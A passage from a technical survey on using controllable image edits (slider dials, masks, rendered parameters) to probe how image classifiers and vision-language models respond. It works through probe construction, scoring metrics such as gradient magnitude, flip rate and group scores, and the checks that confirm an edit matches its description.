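Another approach keeps the setting between "no edit" and "full edit" by blending two predictions, one for the instruction and one for a neutral sentence such as "keep the image the same". This is the guidance formula with a scale between 0 and 1 and the neutral sentence in place of the empty text. In *SliderEdit++*, Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026) tested this on SlideBench, their set of 285 edits, with eight pictures per edit. Two VLMs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared neighbouring pictures, shown in random order, and picked the one with the stronger edit. They picked the later picture in the series in only 64%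 of comparisons, with ties counted as failures. Even a linear blend of predictions doesn't seem to give a steady progression of pictures.

### Training a slider

Developers can also train a model so that one of its settings controls the strength of an edit. *Concept Sliders* (2023) did this for one attribute at a time with a low-rank adapter, a small set of corrections to the network's weights:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,BA$$

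$W_0$ holds the original weights, $BA$ is the product of two thin matrices, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the edit. If an original weight is 0.80 and its correction is 0.05, then $\alpha = 2$ gives 0.90 and $\alpha = -2$ gives 0.70, which pushes the attribute the other way. For an age slider, the developers train the adapter until the adapted network's prediction for "person" matches the original network's prediction for "person" plus a multiple of the difference between its predictions for "old person" and "young person". The direction comes from a pair of prompts, as it does in Yang and colleagues' rotation, but here training stores it in the weights of an image generator. According to *FreeSliders* (2025), the adapter takes effect only after a chosen step. The earlier steps, which settle most of the layout, use the original weights.

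Concept Sliders needs new training for every attribute and was meant for pictures that the model generates rather than photographs. Parihar and colleagues compared 11 ready-made sliders with their own system, Kontinuous Kontext, and found that the sliders often changed the picture too little. Kontinuous Kontext gives the editor FLUX.1 Kontext an extra input, a strength between 0 and 1, and works with any instruction that the editor can follow. To train it, they used FLUX.1 Kontext to edit 110,000 pictures at full strength and a morphing program to fill in the stages between. They then discarded uneven or damaged sequences, which left about 64,000. They did not measure the attribute itself at any stage. The morphing program placed a picture labelled 0.5 halfway through the sequence, but that picture may not show half the change in an attribute such as age or shape.

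For smoothness, Parihar and colleagues use a score called the triangle deficit. For three successive pictures, it compares the route through the middle one with the direct route from the first to the third:

$$\frac{d(1,2) + d(2,3) - d(1,3)}{d(1,3)}$$

The score is zero if the middle picture lies on a straight line between the other two. It therefore measures detours and reveals little about the size of the steps. Three pictures at positions 0, 0.9 and 1 on a straight line score zero, although the first step is nine times as large as the second. Endo and colleagues report a nearly perfect 0.01 for FlowSlider on the same kind of score, but its steps may still be unequal. Parihar and colleagues separately plotted each picture's distance from the original. With their method, this distance grew more nearly in proportion to the setting than with the morphing methods they compared.

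The adapters in *SliderEdit* (2025) give each part of a compound instruction its own slider, so a tester could darken the fur and lengthen the ears independently. Zarei and colleagues explain that training covers only the full edit and no edit, so nothing controls the settings in between. In their examples, hair stayed one colour over much of the range and then changed suddenly. To make the change steadier, SliderEdit++ takes two random settings and their midpoint during training, and penalises the network if its prediction at the midpoint isn't the average of its predictions at the other two. A second penalty applies the same rule to features of the decoded picture, because a steady change in the latent can still look sudden once decoded.

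Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *UniSlider*, wrote equal steps into the definition of the dial. If $D$ is the visual distance between two pictures, the picture $x_s$ at setting $s$ should satisfy

$$D(x_{\text{source}}, x_s) = s\,D(x_{\text{source}}, x_{\text{edit}})$$

They name three ways sliders fail: dead zones, where the picture hardly changes; jumps, where it changes too much; and reversals, where moving the slider forward undoes part of the edit. The clearest evidence on equal steps is their measure of unevenness, which is the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by the average step size. It is 0 when all steps are equal. The table lists this measure beside the results of the VLM comparisons on SlideBench.

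| Dial | Later picture judged stronger (Zarei and colleagues) | Unevenness of steps (Serrano-Lozano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Blend with a neutral prediction | 64% | not tested |
| Kontinuous Kontext | 70% | 1.15 |
| SliderEdit | 62% | 1.20 |
| SliderEdit++ | 78% | not tested |
| FlowSlider | not tested | 0.68 |
| UniSlider | not tested | 0.65 |

Even the best value in the last column is far from zero. A dial would score 0.65 if half its steps were about a third of the average size and the other half were nearly five times as large as the small ones. FlowSlider scored close to 0.65 but finished last on both questions of the accompanying user study, so its evenness may not matter much.

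Each of these papers ranks its own method first, so the rankings call for some caution. Part of SliderEdit++'s lead comes from its newer underlying editor, since the original SliderEdit training already reached 72% on that editor. Zarei and colleagues also score how evenly the pictures change, but a steady slider and an abrupt one get similar scores. If eight pictures cover a total distance of 0.5, equal steps score 1 and a single jump scores 0.84. They then multiply this score by the strength of the edit, so a stronger edit can raise the result as much as a smoother one.

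A tester can relabel an uneven dial according to how much the picture changes between settings. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues do this to correct the remaining unevenness in UniSlider. They generate pictures at several settings, measure the distances between them, add new settings wherever the gap is largest, and then relabel the scale to match the measured distances. The same method could correct any dial with dead zones and jumps, but not one with reversals, because then two different settings lie at the same distance from the original. The distance also includes every visible change, so if the background drifts while a dumpling becomes triangular, the drift moves the relabelled dial forward as well.

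### Asking for "slightly" more

Many commercial editors accept only pictures and text, so the strength of an edit has to be set through wording, such as "slightly darker", "darker" or "much darker". In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) edited photographs with two recent editors, FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, but each instruction asked for one finished change, such as turning a red traffic light green. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of graded wording on editors of this generation, so it is unclear whether "slightly" and "much" give evenly spaced pictures, or even pictures in the right order.

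Adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" stand for fairly regular amounts to people. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) cites a 1959 survey in which such adverbs could act as stable multipliers of an adjective's intensity. Image editors probably respond less regularly. When Parihar and colleagues gave FLUX.1 Kontext the edit strength as extra text, the pictures changed abruptly between neighbouring settings. The triangle deficit was 1.47, compared with 0.33 for their final design. They concluded that the text embedding space isn't smooth enough for controlling edit strength.

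Exact numbers in the instruction don't help much either. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NumeriKontrol*, fine-tuned FLUX.1 Kontext on instructions that contained numbers, but it learned to produce roughly the average edit and ignored the number almost entirely. Both findings concern one editor from 2025, and newer editors, which often contain a stronger language model, may do better.

Each wording also starts a separate generation, so the "slightly darker" dog may sit differently from the "much darker" one. Endo and colleagues reused the same starting noise at every setting to reduce such differences, but not every commercial editor allows this. If wording is the only way to control the extent of the edit, it seems safer to measure the result, for instance as the average brightness of the fur, and use that measurement as the extent.

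### Keeping the edit inside a region

All of these dials act on the whole picture, and an edit meant for one object can spill into its surroundings. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "edits leakage" in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. Editors such as Prompt-to-Prompt find the object through cross-attention maps, which locate it only roughly, so recolouring a bus may also tint the street beside it.

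A mask marks which pixels belong to the object, which reduces leakage into the rest of the picture but doesn't rule it out. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used masks to test VLMs that answer questions about photographs. They had GPT-4o rewrite a question with one thing changed, such as "green" for "red". They took a box around the object from the dataset's annotations or an object detector. SAM, a segmentation model, then traced the object's outline within the box, and PowerPaint, an inpainting editor, repainted the area inside the outline to match the new wording. The researchers checked the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had altered something outside the region.

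Slider-based editors can use a mask in a similar way. During denoising, the editor overwrites everything outside the mask with the source picture's own latent, mixed with the amount of noise that belongs to that step:

$$z_t \leftarrow m \odot z_t + (1 - m) \odot \bigl[(1 - \sigma_t)\,z_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon\bigr]$$

Here $m$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, $z_0$ is the latent of the source, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. Zarei and colleagues do this only in the last two steps, which keeps the edit strong and the border smooth. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues also allow mask values between 0 and 1, so the edit fades out towards the edge.

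Masks work well for changing colour, material and texture. They are awkward for shape and size because the mask follows the outline of the old object. The corners of a triangular dumpling don't fit inside a half-moon mask, and a smaller dumpling exposes a strip of plate that the editor must fill in. A wider mask leaves room for the new shape but also lets the editor change the area around it. If the shadow falls outside the mask, it keeps the shape of the old dumpling, and the tested model might respond to the mismatch.

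### Turning words into exact parameters

Some attributes can be measured as a number, so the text only has to identify which number to change. For size, a tester can cut the object out of the photograph, scale it by a known factor and paste it back. Yin and colleagues do this to test segmentation models, which label every pixel with the object it belongs to. They move or rescale the cut-out, and an inpainting model restores the background, guided by a VLM's description of it. ImageNet-E, an earlier test set, similarly varied the size, position and rotation of objects in ImageNet photographs. Yin and colleagues note that its diffusion model took no text and had trouble restoring the background.

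A factor of 1 leaves the object unchanged, and a factor of 0.5 exactly halves its width and height. The object keeps its shape and colour but loses some detail. No other dial for photographs is as precise. But a car shrunk to half its size in the middle of a road may look like a toy, or seem to float if its wheels no longer touch the ground. If a VLM then fails to recognise the car, the cause may be the odd scene rather than the car's size.

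A renderer, the software that draws a picture from a three-dimensional scene, avoids this because it recomputes shadows and perspective for every setting. Xu and colleagues used two renderers, Blender and Unreal Engine, to produce training pictures for an editor that takes numbers. They rotated objects from −90° to 90°, with 180 positions in the dataset, and animated the faces of 100 artificial people. Rotation is measured in degrees, but a smile has no standard unit, so they set the neutral face at 0 and the target expression at 10. A setting of 5 is exact in the software, but it need not look like half a smile to a person.

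Even when a parameter is exact, equal increases in it may not produce equal visual changes. Xu and colleagues photographed 200 scenes at ISO settings (the camera's sensitivity to light) from 100 to 8,000. Each doubling of ISO brightens the picture by one stop, so going from 100 to 200 has an obvious effect, while going from 7,900 to 8,000 changes the brightness by about a fiftieth of a stop. For a setting like this, a tester gets more even steps by multiplying by a constant factor than by adding a constant amount.

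The finished editor, NumeriKontrol, brings some of this precision to ordinary photographs. A small network turns the number into an extra input, together with a label for the type of edit. The label distinguishes 10 centimetres from 10 degrees. The range of an edit still depends on the training pictures. NumeriKontrol produced faint smiles because the rendered faces it was trained on smiled only faintly.

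Charts and diagrams allow the tightest control because a program draws them. To test whether a VLM reads a bar chart correctly, a tester can change one value in the code from 40 to 80 and redraw the chart. The tester has to fix the axis first, because plotting software often rescales it to fit the tallest bar, which would shrink all the other bars. Editors that repaint from an instruction are far less exact on this kind of image. In *Beyond Plausibility* (2026), a test of fine-grained edits to structured assets, GPT-Image-2 scored 47.13 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 20.47 on a combined score that penalises weakness in any one respect.

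A language model that writes the code or sets the renderer's parameters still has to turn a vague phrase like "slightly larger" into a number, perhaps a factor of 1.1 one time and 1.3 the next. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* examines whether language models turn such words into numbers that are stable, correctly ordered and independent of context. Unlike with a diffusion editor, the tester can read the chosen number and correct it.

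Using exact parameters in a renderer can make images less realistic and limits the edits a tester can make. Xu and colleagues used a real camera because renderers failed to reproduce camera effects convincingly. Parihar and colleagues found that MARBLE, a material slider trained on pictures made from three-dimensional models, struggled with complex photographs and jumped to the full effect at low settings. A VLM trained mostly on photographs may likewise treat a rendered dumpling differently from a real one, even when both have the same shape. The tester can also vary only what the scene has a parameter for. Rotating a dumpling takes one number, but making it more triangular requires someone to model the dough, and an ordinary renderer has no setting for "more like a watercolour".

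## How is a probe built, and how is the model's response scored?

A probe is an edited picture paired with a rule for scoring the model's response. The tester has to decide which changes to try, which edits to discard, and whether to count wrong answers, changed answers or shifts in confidence. The choice of score matters because the same outputs can look serious on one score and harmless on another.

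### A dog sled without huskies

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) built an early pipeline that automatically chooses edits, makes them and scores the result. They tested three ImageNet-trained classifiers and CLIP on photographs from 15 ImageNet classes that models tend to recognise partly from context, such as "seat belt" and "howler monkey".

One of the photographs shows huskies pulling a dog sled. A captioning model describes it in at least 20 words, and a language model rewrites the caption with one thing changed, in this case replacing the huskies with schnauzers. The change can be to the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the kind of picture, such as a painting instead of a photo. A filter discards the rewrite if the new words are too close in meaning to the correct label, because the label has to stay true. It also discards the rewrite if the new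 words are too close in meaning to the ones they replace, because then hardly anything would change.

Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, using Prompt-to-Prompt and inversion. The result stays closer to the original if more of the denoising steps reuse the original's attention maps. A new background needs more freedom than a new breed of dog, so the program tries six settings and checks the results with CLIP. The main check compares the change in the picture with the change in the caption:

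$$\cos\bigl(E_I(x') - E_I(x),\; E_T(c') - E_T(c)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ and $c$ are the original picture and caption, $x'$ and $c'$ are the edited ones, and $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The maximum score is 1, but a picture needs only 0.2 to pass. Prabhu and colleagues print the formula as one minus this cosine, but they presumably used the cosine itself, since they keep pictures that score above the threshold. The edited picture must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

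ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph of huskies "dog sled" but misclassified the version with schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few images of schnauzers pulling sleds. Its confidence also fell sharply when they changed the huskies to other popular sled dogs, where a lack of training examples is a less likely explanation.

From 750 photographs, the pipeline produced 781 edits that passed every filter. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

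| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Regenerated with the caption unchanged | 79.9 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| One random word of the caption changed | 78.8 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 50.1 |
| LANCE edits | 74.0 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 48.3 |

Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. The regenerated photographs show that merely passing a picture through the editor has almost no effect on accuracy. They don't show that a real edit is equally harmless, since it requires the editor to generate new content.

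Some of the drop may come from labels that no longer fit the edited pictures. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 of these pictures, and the raters found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. One edit turned a typewriter labeled "space bar" into a stapler, which has no space bar. If 5% of the labels had become wrong, a model that is normally right 80% of the time could lose 4 points even if its answers fit the edited pictures. That is nearly the whole drop for ConvNeXt, though a sample of 50 is too small to establish how much of the drop came from wrong labels.

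They also calculated accuracy separately for the originals and the edits, but the pipeline produced more edits for some classes, such as "swimming cap", than for others, such as "hockey puck". Suppose a model scores 90% on one class and 60% on the other. If the first class makes up half of the originals but only a third of the edits, average accuracy falls from 75% to 70% even if no edit affects any answer. Comparing each edited picture with its own original avoids this.

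Prabhu and colleagues compared the five kinds of change using the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. They measured the absolute change in the probability the model gave to the correct label, so an increase counted as much as an equal decrease. Changes to the background had the largest effect, followed by changes to the kind of picture. But the raters also gave background edits the lowest marks for carrying out the instruction, 3.3 out of 5, partly because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. The ranking may therefore partly reflect unintended changes in those edits.

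Li, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, reused the pipeline to find weaknesses and then fine-tuned classifiers on the edited pictures. They measured top-5 accuracy, a much more lenient score that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. In the LANCE results, CLIP lost 8.0 points of ordinary accuracy but only 2.6 points of top-5 accuracy, so the right label had often dropped only a few places in the model's ranking.

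### Two pictures and two captions

LANCE makes edits that should not change the label. A tester can also make an edit that should change the model's answer, and check that it does. This second test requires two pictures, each with its own caption, like the pairs that Manea and colleagues used.

Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, made 17,410 such pairs by swapping one noun in a caption, so that a child holds a toy instead of a remote control. They used Prompt-to-Prompt to generate both pictures rather than starting from a photograph. For each caption pair, they generated 100 versions and automatically kept the one with the best directional similarity, the same CLIP measure as in LANCE. Neither picture has the advantage of being a real photograph, but a model's failure may reflect trouble with generated pictures in general.

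For each pair, Le and colleagues measured how much higher a model scored the right match than the wrong one. When the wrong match was a random photograph or caption, the margins were large. With the edited alternatives, they shrank for all three models tested, including CLIP, and many became negative. But human annotators also matched only 73% of the pictures to the right caption, and 67% of those made from the altered captions. Faulty pictures also affected a retrieval test, in which the model Flava had to find a picture's caption. Its success rate was 57% lower than on real COCO photographs. When the test was limited to pictures that annotators had matched correctly, the drop was 47%, so faulty pictures seem to explain some of the failures, but far from all.

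A model that helps to select the test pictures may have an advantage over the other models tested on them. Le and colleagues kept CLIP out of their main retrieval results because it had helped to select their pictures. But Prabhu and colleagues filtered their pictures with CLIP and then tested it on them, and *VisMin* screened its pictures with one version of LLaVA, an answering model, and then tested a later version.

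VisMin also sharpened the scoring. Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *VisMin*, collected 2,084 pairs that differ in one object, one attribute, the number of objects or their positions. Automatic filtering removed 75% of the generated pictures, and human checkers then discarded most of the rest. For two pictures $I_0$ and $I_1$ with captions $C_0$ and $C_1$, and a matching score $s$, each pair can earn three points:

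- The text score is 1 if each picture prefers its own caption: $s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_1,I_0)$ and $s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_0,I_1)$.
- The image score is 1 if each caption prefers its own picture: $s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_0,I_1)$ and $s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_1,I_0)$.
- The group score is 1 if both of the others are.

Some invented similarities for two dumplings show why the text score isn't enough.

| Caption | Half-moon picture | Triangular picture |
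|---|---|---|
| "A half-moon dumpling" | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| "A triangular dumpling" | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Within each picture's column, the correct caption scores higher, so the text score is 1. But both captions score higher with the triangular picture, perhaps because the editor made it sharper, so the image and group scores are both 0. A tester who compared only captions would miss this.

If the four similarities were random, the text and image scores would each average 25%. The group score would average 16.7%, because it requires both correct matches to beat both wrong ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders. A model that cannot distinguish the two pictures gets a text score of 0, far below the random average. It gives each caption nearly the same score with both pictures, so the same caption scores higher for both, and only half of the single comparisons are right.

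This probably explains the otherwise puzzling scores of the largest CLIP model tested, which had a text score of 9.2% and a group score of 1.5% when two objects had swapped places. These scores suggest that the model barely detected the swap, not that it had learned positions backwards. Its group score was 78.1% for changed objects and 57.8% for changed attributes.

Answering models don't produce similarities, so Awal and colleagues asked them four separate questions, each with two options. Pure guessing earns the group point in only one of 16 pairs on average, so the 16.7% chance level they list is too high for these models. The way of asking had a large effect. For changed objects, LLaVA 1.6 had a text score of 93.0% but an image score of only 32.8%. It accepted one picture at a time, so the researchers stacked the two vertically in a single image. Idefics2, which can take several pictures,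 had a text score of 95.4% and an image score of 69.4%. For attributes, GPT-4o's group score of 87.1% exceeded the human annotators' 76.9%. Either some of the items were unclear or the annotators were careless, so a model's errors on attribute items need checking.

### Measuring the whole curve

Paired scoring covers two points, before and after. With a series of edits, a tester can also see how the model's output changes in between. Penzel and Denzler summarise this with the expected property gradient magnitude, which is the average size of the change per step:

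$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lvert\nabla_X\rvert\bigr] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lvert\nabla f(x_i)\bigr\rvert$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for the picture at setting $x_i$, and $n$ is the number of pictures. A value of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. Because there are pictures only at certain settings, Penzel and Denzler estimate the gradient by finite differences. At each setting inside the range, the estimate is half the difference between the outputs at the two neighbouring settings. At each end, it is the difference between the output there and the output at the only neighbouring setting.

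In an invented example, a tester darkens a dog's fur over five settings and records the classifier's output for "cat" at each one. An output above 0.5 counts as a cat.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for "cat" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

At setting 2, for example, the gradient is half the difference between 0.75 and 0.15, or 0.30. The average of the five gradients is 0.15, and the answer flips between settings 2 and 3.

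Random fluctuations also produce gradients, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs, recalculate the score, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as extreme as the original. They call the response significant if the p-value is below 0.01.

The original score can be extreme by being either unusually low or unusually high, so the test has to consider both directions. If a model responds smoothly, neighbouring outputs are similar and shuffling them nearly always makes the steps larger, so the original score is unusually low. A regular zigzag can produce an unusually high score. In either case, the test detects whether the outputs follow a pattern, and even a tiny effect can pass.

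A large effect can also fail the significance test if there are too few pictures. Five outputs have 120 possible orders. In the example, eight of them, including the original order, give the lowest possible score of 0.15, so p is 8/120, or about 0.07. The response isn't significant, although the output rose by 70 points. No series of five can pass. Reversing the order never changes the score, so p is always at least 2/120, or about 0.017, which is still above the threshold.

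### Cats, dogs and a turntable

Penzel and Denzler tried the score on their three cat-and-dog classifiers, knowing which ones depended on fur colour. They obtained these results using the single photograph of a dog.

| Classifier | Score for fur colour | Flip | Score for background | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a normal mix | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
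| Trained on light cats and dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

The score clearly separates fur colour from background, but it hardly separates the skewed classifiers from the normal one. The flips do show that difference, whereas a tester who had only the magnitudes would conclude that all three classifiers depend on fur colour about equally.

The score also doesn't show the direction of a change, because the formula uses absolute values. As the light dog grew darker, the skewed classifier trained on dark cats switched from a correct "dog" to "cat", while the one trained on dark dogs switched from "cat" to a correct "dog". Their scores differ by only 0.0001.

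Much of the normal classifier's high score probably came from its output going up and down. The guidance scale rose from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 pictures. Over the 91 steps between them, an average change of 0.0110 adds up to about 1.0, a complete swing from one answer to the other. The normal classifier's changes add up to about 0.9, but its output never crossed 0.5, so it cannot have moved that far in one direction.

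Averaging over several photographs should cancel some of that movement, and the gap did widen when Penzel and Denzler scored the average output for ten cats. The normal classifier scored 0.0064, against 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the skewed ones. However, the flips occurred at different settings for different cats. Averaging these sudden jumps produces what looks like a gentle slope, so the average curve can misrepresent how the output changes for any single photograph.

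All six responses in the table were statistically significant, including the background's score of 0.00006, which is a change of about half a percentage point across the whole series. A tester who reported only "significant, p below 0.01" would leave out that the classifier practically ignores the background.

In their test of skin-lesion classifiers, the magnitude alone was much more informative. Pasting coloured patches beside melanomas gave a score of 0.0053 for a ResNet18 trained on data where such patches appeared beside healthy moles, and 0.0006 for one trained without patches. The unbiased classifiers' outputs hardly changed, so there was little to inflate their scores.

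In another experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained eight kinds of network to tell young faces from old ones, and after every round of training they measured the response to greying one young person's hair. Higher scores, which indicate larger responses, generally went with more flips, but not always. A ConvMixer network pretrained on ImageNet had an average score of 0.0145 and flipped at 32 of the 101 points tested, while one trained from scratch had a lower score, 0.0114, but flipped at 49. For a second young face, grey hair had almost no effect on any of the networks. They suspect that visible makeup, which is also associated with youth in the training data, outweighed the hair. Results from a single photograph therefore don't reliably show what a model uses in general.

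The turntable test of CLIP used pictures of rotating toys instead of text-guided edits, so no editor could have altered anything else. Penzel and Denzler compared each picture with ten text descriptions. Similarity to the correct animal was highest when the toy stood sideways and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. Similarity to the wrong animals peaked close to those low points. The responses were all significant and were consistent across the different descriptions. Comparing only the first and last pictures would have shown no effect of orientation, because a full turn returns the toy to its starting position.

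### What each score can hide

Penzel and Denzler give an example of a response that rises and then falls. If a young person's brown hair gradually turns grey, an age classifier may start to answer "old". If the hair then turns completely white, the classifier may go back to "young", because white or platinum hair is also fashionable among young people. A test that used only brown and white hair would miss both changes.

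The next table compares this kind of response with three others, using invented outputs for a photograph of a dog. As before, the model answers "cat" when its output is above 0.5. The last column gives the share of the range over which the model keeps its original answer, which Yang and colleagues call the invariance probability. It is estimated here by linear interpolation between the five outputs.

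| Response | Output for "cat" at five settings | Answer at full edit | Total change | Gradient magnitude | Share of range unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.75, 0.80 | flipped | +0.70 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Rise and fall, no flip | 0.10, 0.35, 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 | same | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Rise and fall, two flips | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 | same | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
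| Close call | 0.48, 0.49, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | flipped | +0.05 | 0.012 | 0.38 |

The gradient magnitude does not distinguish the steady rise from the rise and fall without a flip. Comparing only the start and end misses both responses that return to their starting value. The close call scores worst on the share of the range over which the prediction stays the same, although the output barely moved. Its prediction flipped because the classifier's confidence on the original photograph was already low, and any slight change might have had the same effect.

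The flip rate is the share of photographs in a set whose answer changes. It can be much larger than the change in accuracy, which reflects only the net effect. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and an edit makes 12 of those answers wrong but corrects 8 of the others. Accuracy falls by 4 points, to 76%, but at least 20 answers have changed. The two skewed classifiers are the extreme case, since one lost a correct answer and the other gained one, leaving their average accuracy on that dog unchanged. The flip rate doesn't distinguish corrections from mistakes, so a tester should report the flips in each direction separately.

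The scores also respond differently when equal steps in the edit setting produce unequal changes in the picture. If an editor does most of its darkening between two neighbouring settings, an output that keeps rising still changes by the same total amount, so the gradient magnitude changes little. The share of the range unchanged can change a great deal, because it depends on the setting at which the model's answer flips. However, doubling the number of steps over the same range roughly halves the gradient magnitude, so gradient magnitudes from two series are comparable only if both had the same number of steps.

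Neither number shows where in the range the model fails. With a share of 0.67, the answer could change for the last third of the edit or, as with the two flips in the table, only in the middle. In the second case, the age classifier would misjudge people with grey hair but not those with white hair. A tester can tell the two cases apart only from the positions of the flips or from the curve.

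## How is an edit checked against its description?

These scores mean little unless the edited picture matches its description. If the instruction was to make a dumpling triangular, the tester has to check whether the dumpling became triangular (success) and whether everything else stayed the same (preservation). An unchanged label isn't evidence about the effect of shape if the dumpling is still a half-moon. If the dumpling is triangular but now lies on a banana leaf, the leaf may be what changed the label.

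Editors seem to be much better at making the requested change than at leaving the rest of the image alone. Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had three people examine each of 783 edits for *EditInspector*. The edits came from MagicBrush, a collection in which the editor received a mask as well as an instruction. By majority vote, 85% of the edits followed the instruction, but only 8% did so without anything unexpected. The annotators found significant artefacts (distortions nobody had requested) in 38% of the edits, mild ones in 57% and none in only 2%. On average, they listed six differences between an original and its edited version.

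### What similarity scores miss

Several common measures compare embeddings. CLIP-T is the similarity between the edited picture and the target text. It doesn't use the original picture, so a new picture of a triangular dumpling on another table would pass. CLIP-I is the similarity between the edited picture and the original, and the DINO score is the same comparison with an encoder trained only on pictures. Neither uses the text, so an untouched copy of the original gets a perfect score on both.

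Pixel and structural measures also don't show whether an edit matches its description. L2 distance adds up the differences between pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and LPIPS compares features from a vision network. All of them measure how much a picture changed, so a dumpling that became square can score as well as one that became triangular. *A²-Edit* (2026) notes that CLIP-I, DINO and LPIPS also often miss artefacts along the boundary of an edit.

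Directional similarity, the main filter in LANCE, is the cosine between the change in the image embedding and the change in the text embedding. It is high when the two changes point in similar directions, but it does not measure how far the image embedding moved. Suppose the text change from "half-moon" to "triangular" points along the first of three axes. A careful edit folds the dumpling into a triangle and moves the image embedding by (0.05, 0.10, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.45. A careless edit replaces the gyoza with samosas and moves the embedding by (0.30, 0.30, 0.10). This edit contains about three times as much change unrelated to the text, but its cosine is 0.69, so the filter would rank it higher. If the tested model then answered "samosa", the tester would record a flip even though the model had correctly recognised the food.

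At LANCE's threshold of 0.2, the embedding has moved 4.9 times as far in other directions as in the direction of the text.

In *Preserve or Modify?*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such measures can be used to identify a good edit. For each instruction they used three pictures: a good edit supplied with the dataset, a nearly unchanged copy of the original, and a new picture generated from the target text alone. A measure succeeded if it scored the good edit highest, which would happen a third of the time by chance. The table shows the results for 100 edits from TEdBench and 1,053 from MagicBrush.

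| Measure | What it compares with the edited picture | TEdBench | MagicBrush |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T | target text | 31% | 26% |
| CLIP-I | original picture | 28% | 81% |
| DINO | original picture | 28% | 1% |
| LPIPS | original picture | 9% | 0% |
| L2 | original picture | 31% | 0% |
| Directional similarity | original picture and both texts | 35% | 60% |
| AugCLIP | an estimate of the ideal edit | 57% | 89% |

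Directional similarity ranked the newly generated picture above the good edit in 63% of the TEdBench cases and 35% of the MagicBrush cases. The 81% for CLIP-I is surprisingly low, because a measure of resemblance to the original should nearly always rank the near-copy highest. The alteration used to make the copies was meant to be negligible, but it must often have moved CLIP's embedding further than a small local edit did. The figures therefore depend partly on how the researchers made the bad examples.

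AugCLIP, proposed in the same paper, uses a language model that accepts images to list visual attributes of the original and of the target, then finds a boundary between the two sets in CLIP's embedding space. The ideal edit is the smallest shift that takes the original's embedding across that boundary, and an edited image scores well if its embedding is close to the ideal one. This penalises unnecessary change, but AugCLIP still failed to pick the good edit in 43% of the TEdBench cases.

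In a comparison of three editors on another dataset (EditVal), DiffEdit had the highest average directional similarity, 0.23, but human judges ranked it last. They ranked Prompt-to-Prompt first, although it averaged 0.18. A threshold of 0.2 would probably have favoured DiffEdit over Prompt-to-Prompt, and a much stricter threshold would have discarded most edits from all three editors.

The text change used in directional similarity can also be wrong, because measuring it requires a description of the original image. *DiffusionGuard* (2024) took that description from a captioning model and measured the change from the caption to the edit instruction. If the caption is only "a plate of food", the change to "a triangular gyoza" is mostly about gyoza, and the triangular shape has little effect on the score.

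### Counting changed pixels inside and outside a mask

Ding and colleagues check where an edit changed the picture. Their procedure in EDCT-Bench has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the type of edit and the target object from the instruction, such as "change" and "traffic light".
2. A detector draws a box around the target, and the segmentation model SAM 2 traces its outline. They work on the original picture, or on the edited one if the instruction adds an object.
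3. The program widens this mask slightly to allow for the object's edges.
4. It aligns the edited picture with the original by matching visual landmarks and then warping the edited picture to fit.
5. It marks a pixel as changed if the colour and edges differ enough or if SSIM is low at that point.

The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask changed and less than 30% of those outside did:

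$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{changed pixels inside}}{\text{all pixels inside}} > 0.10, \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{changed pixels outside}}{\text{all pixels outside}} < 0.30$$

If an edit fails, the editor tries once more, which fixes about 20% of the failures. Ding and colleagues exclude the rest from scoring.

These limits are loose. If a dumpling fills a tenth of a million-pixel photograph, just over 10,000 of its 100,000 pixels have to change, while almost 270,000 pixels outside it may change, 27 times as many. If a traffic light fills 1% of the frame, almost 300 times as many pixels may change in the background as have to change in the light. A pedestrian could disappear from the crossing, or a parked car could appear, without coming near the limit.

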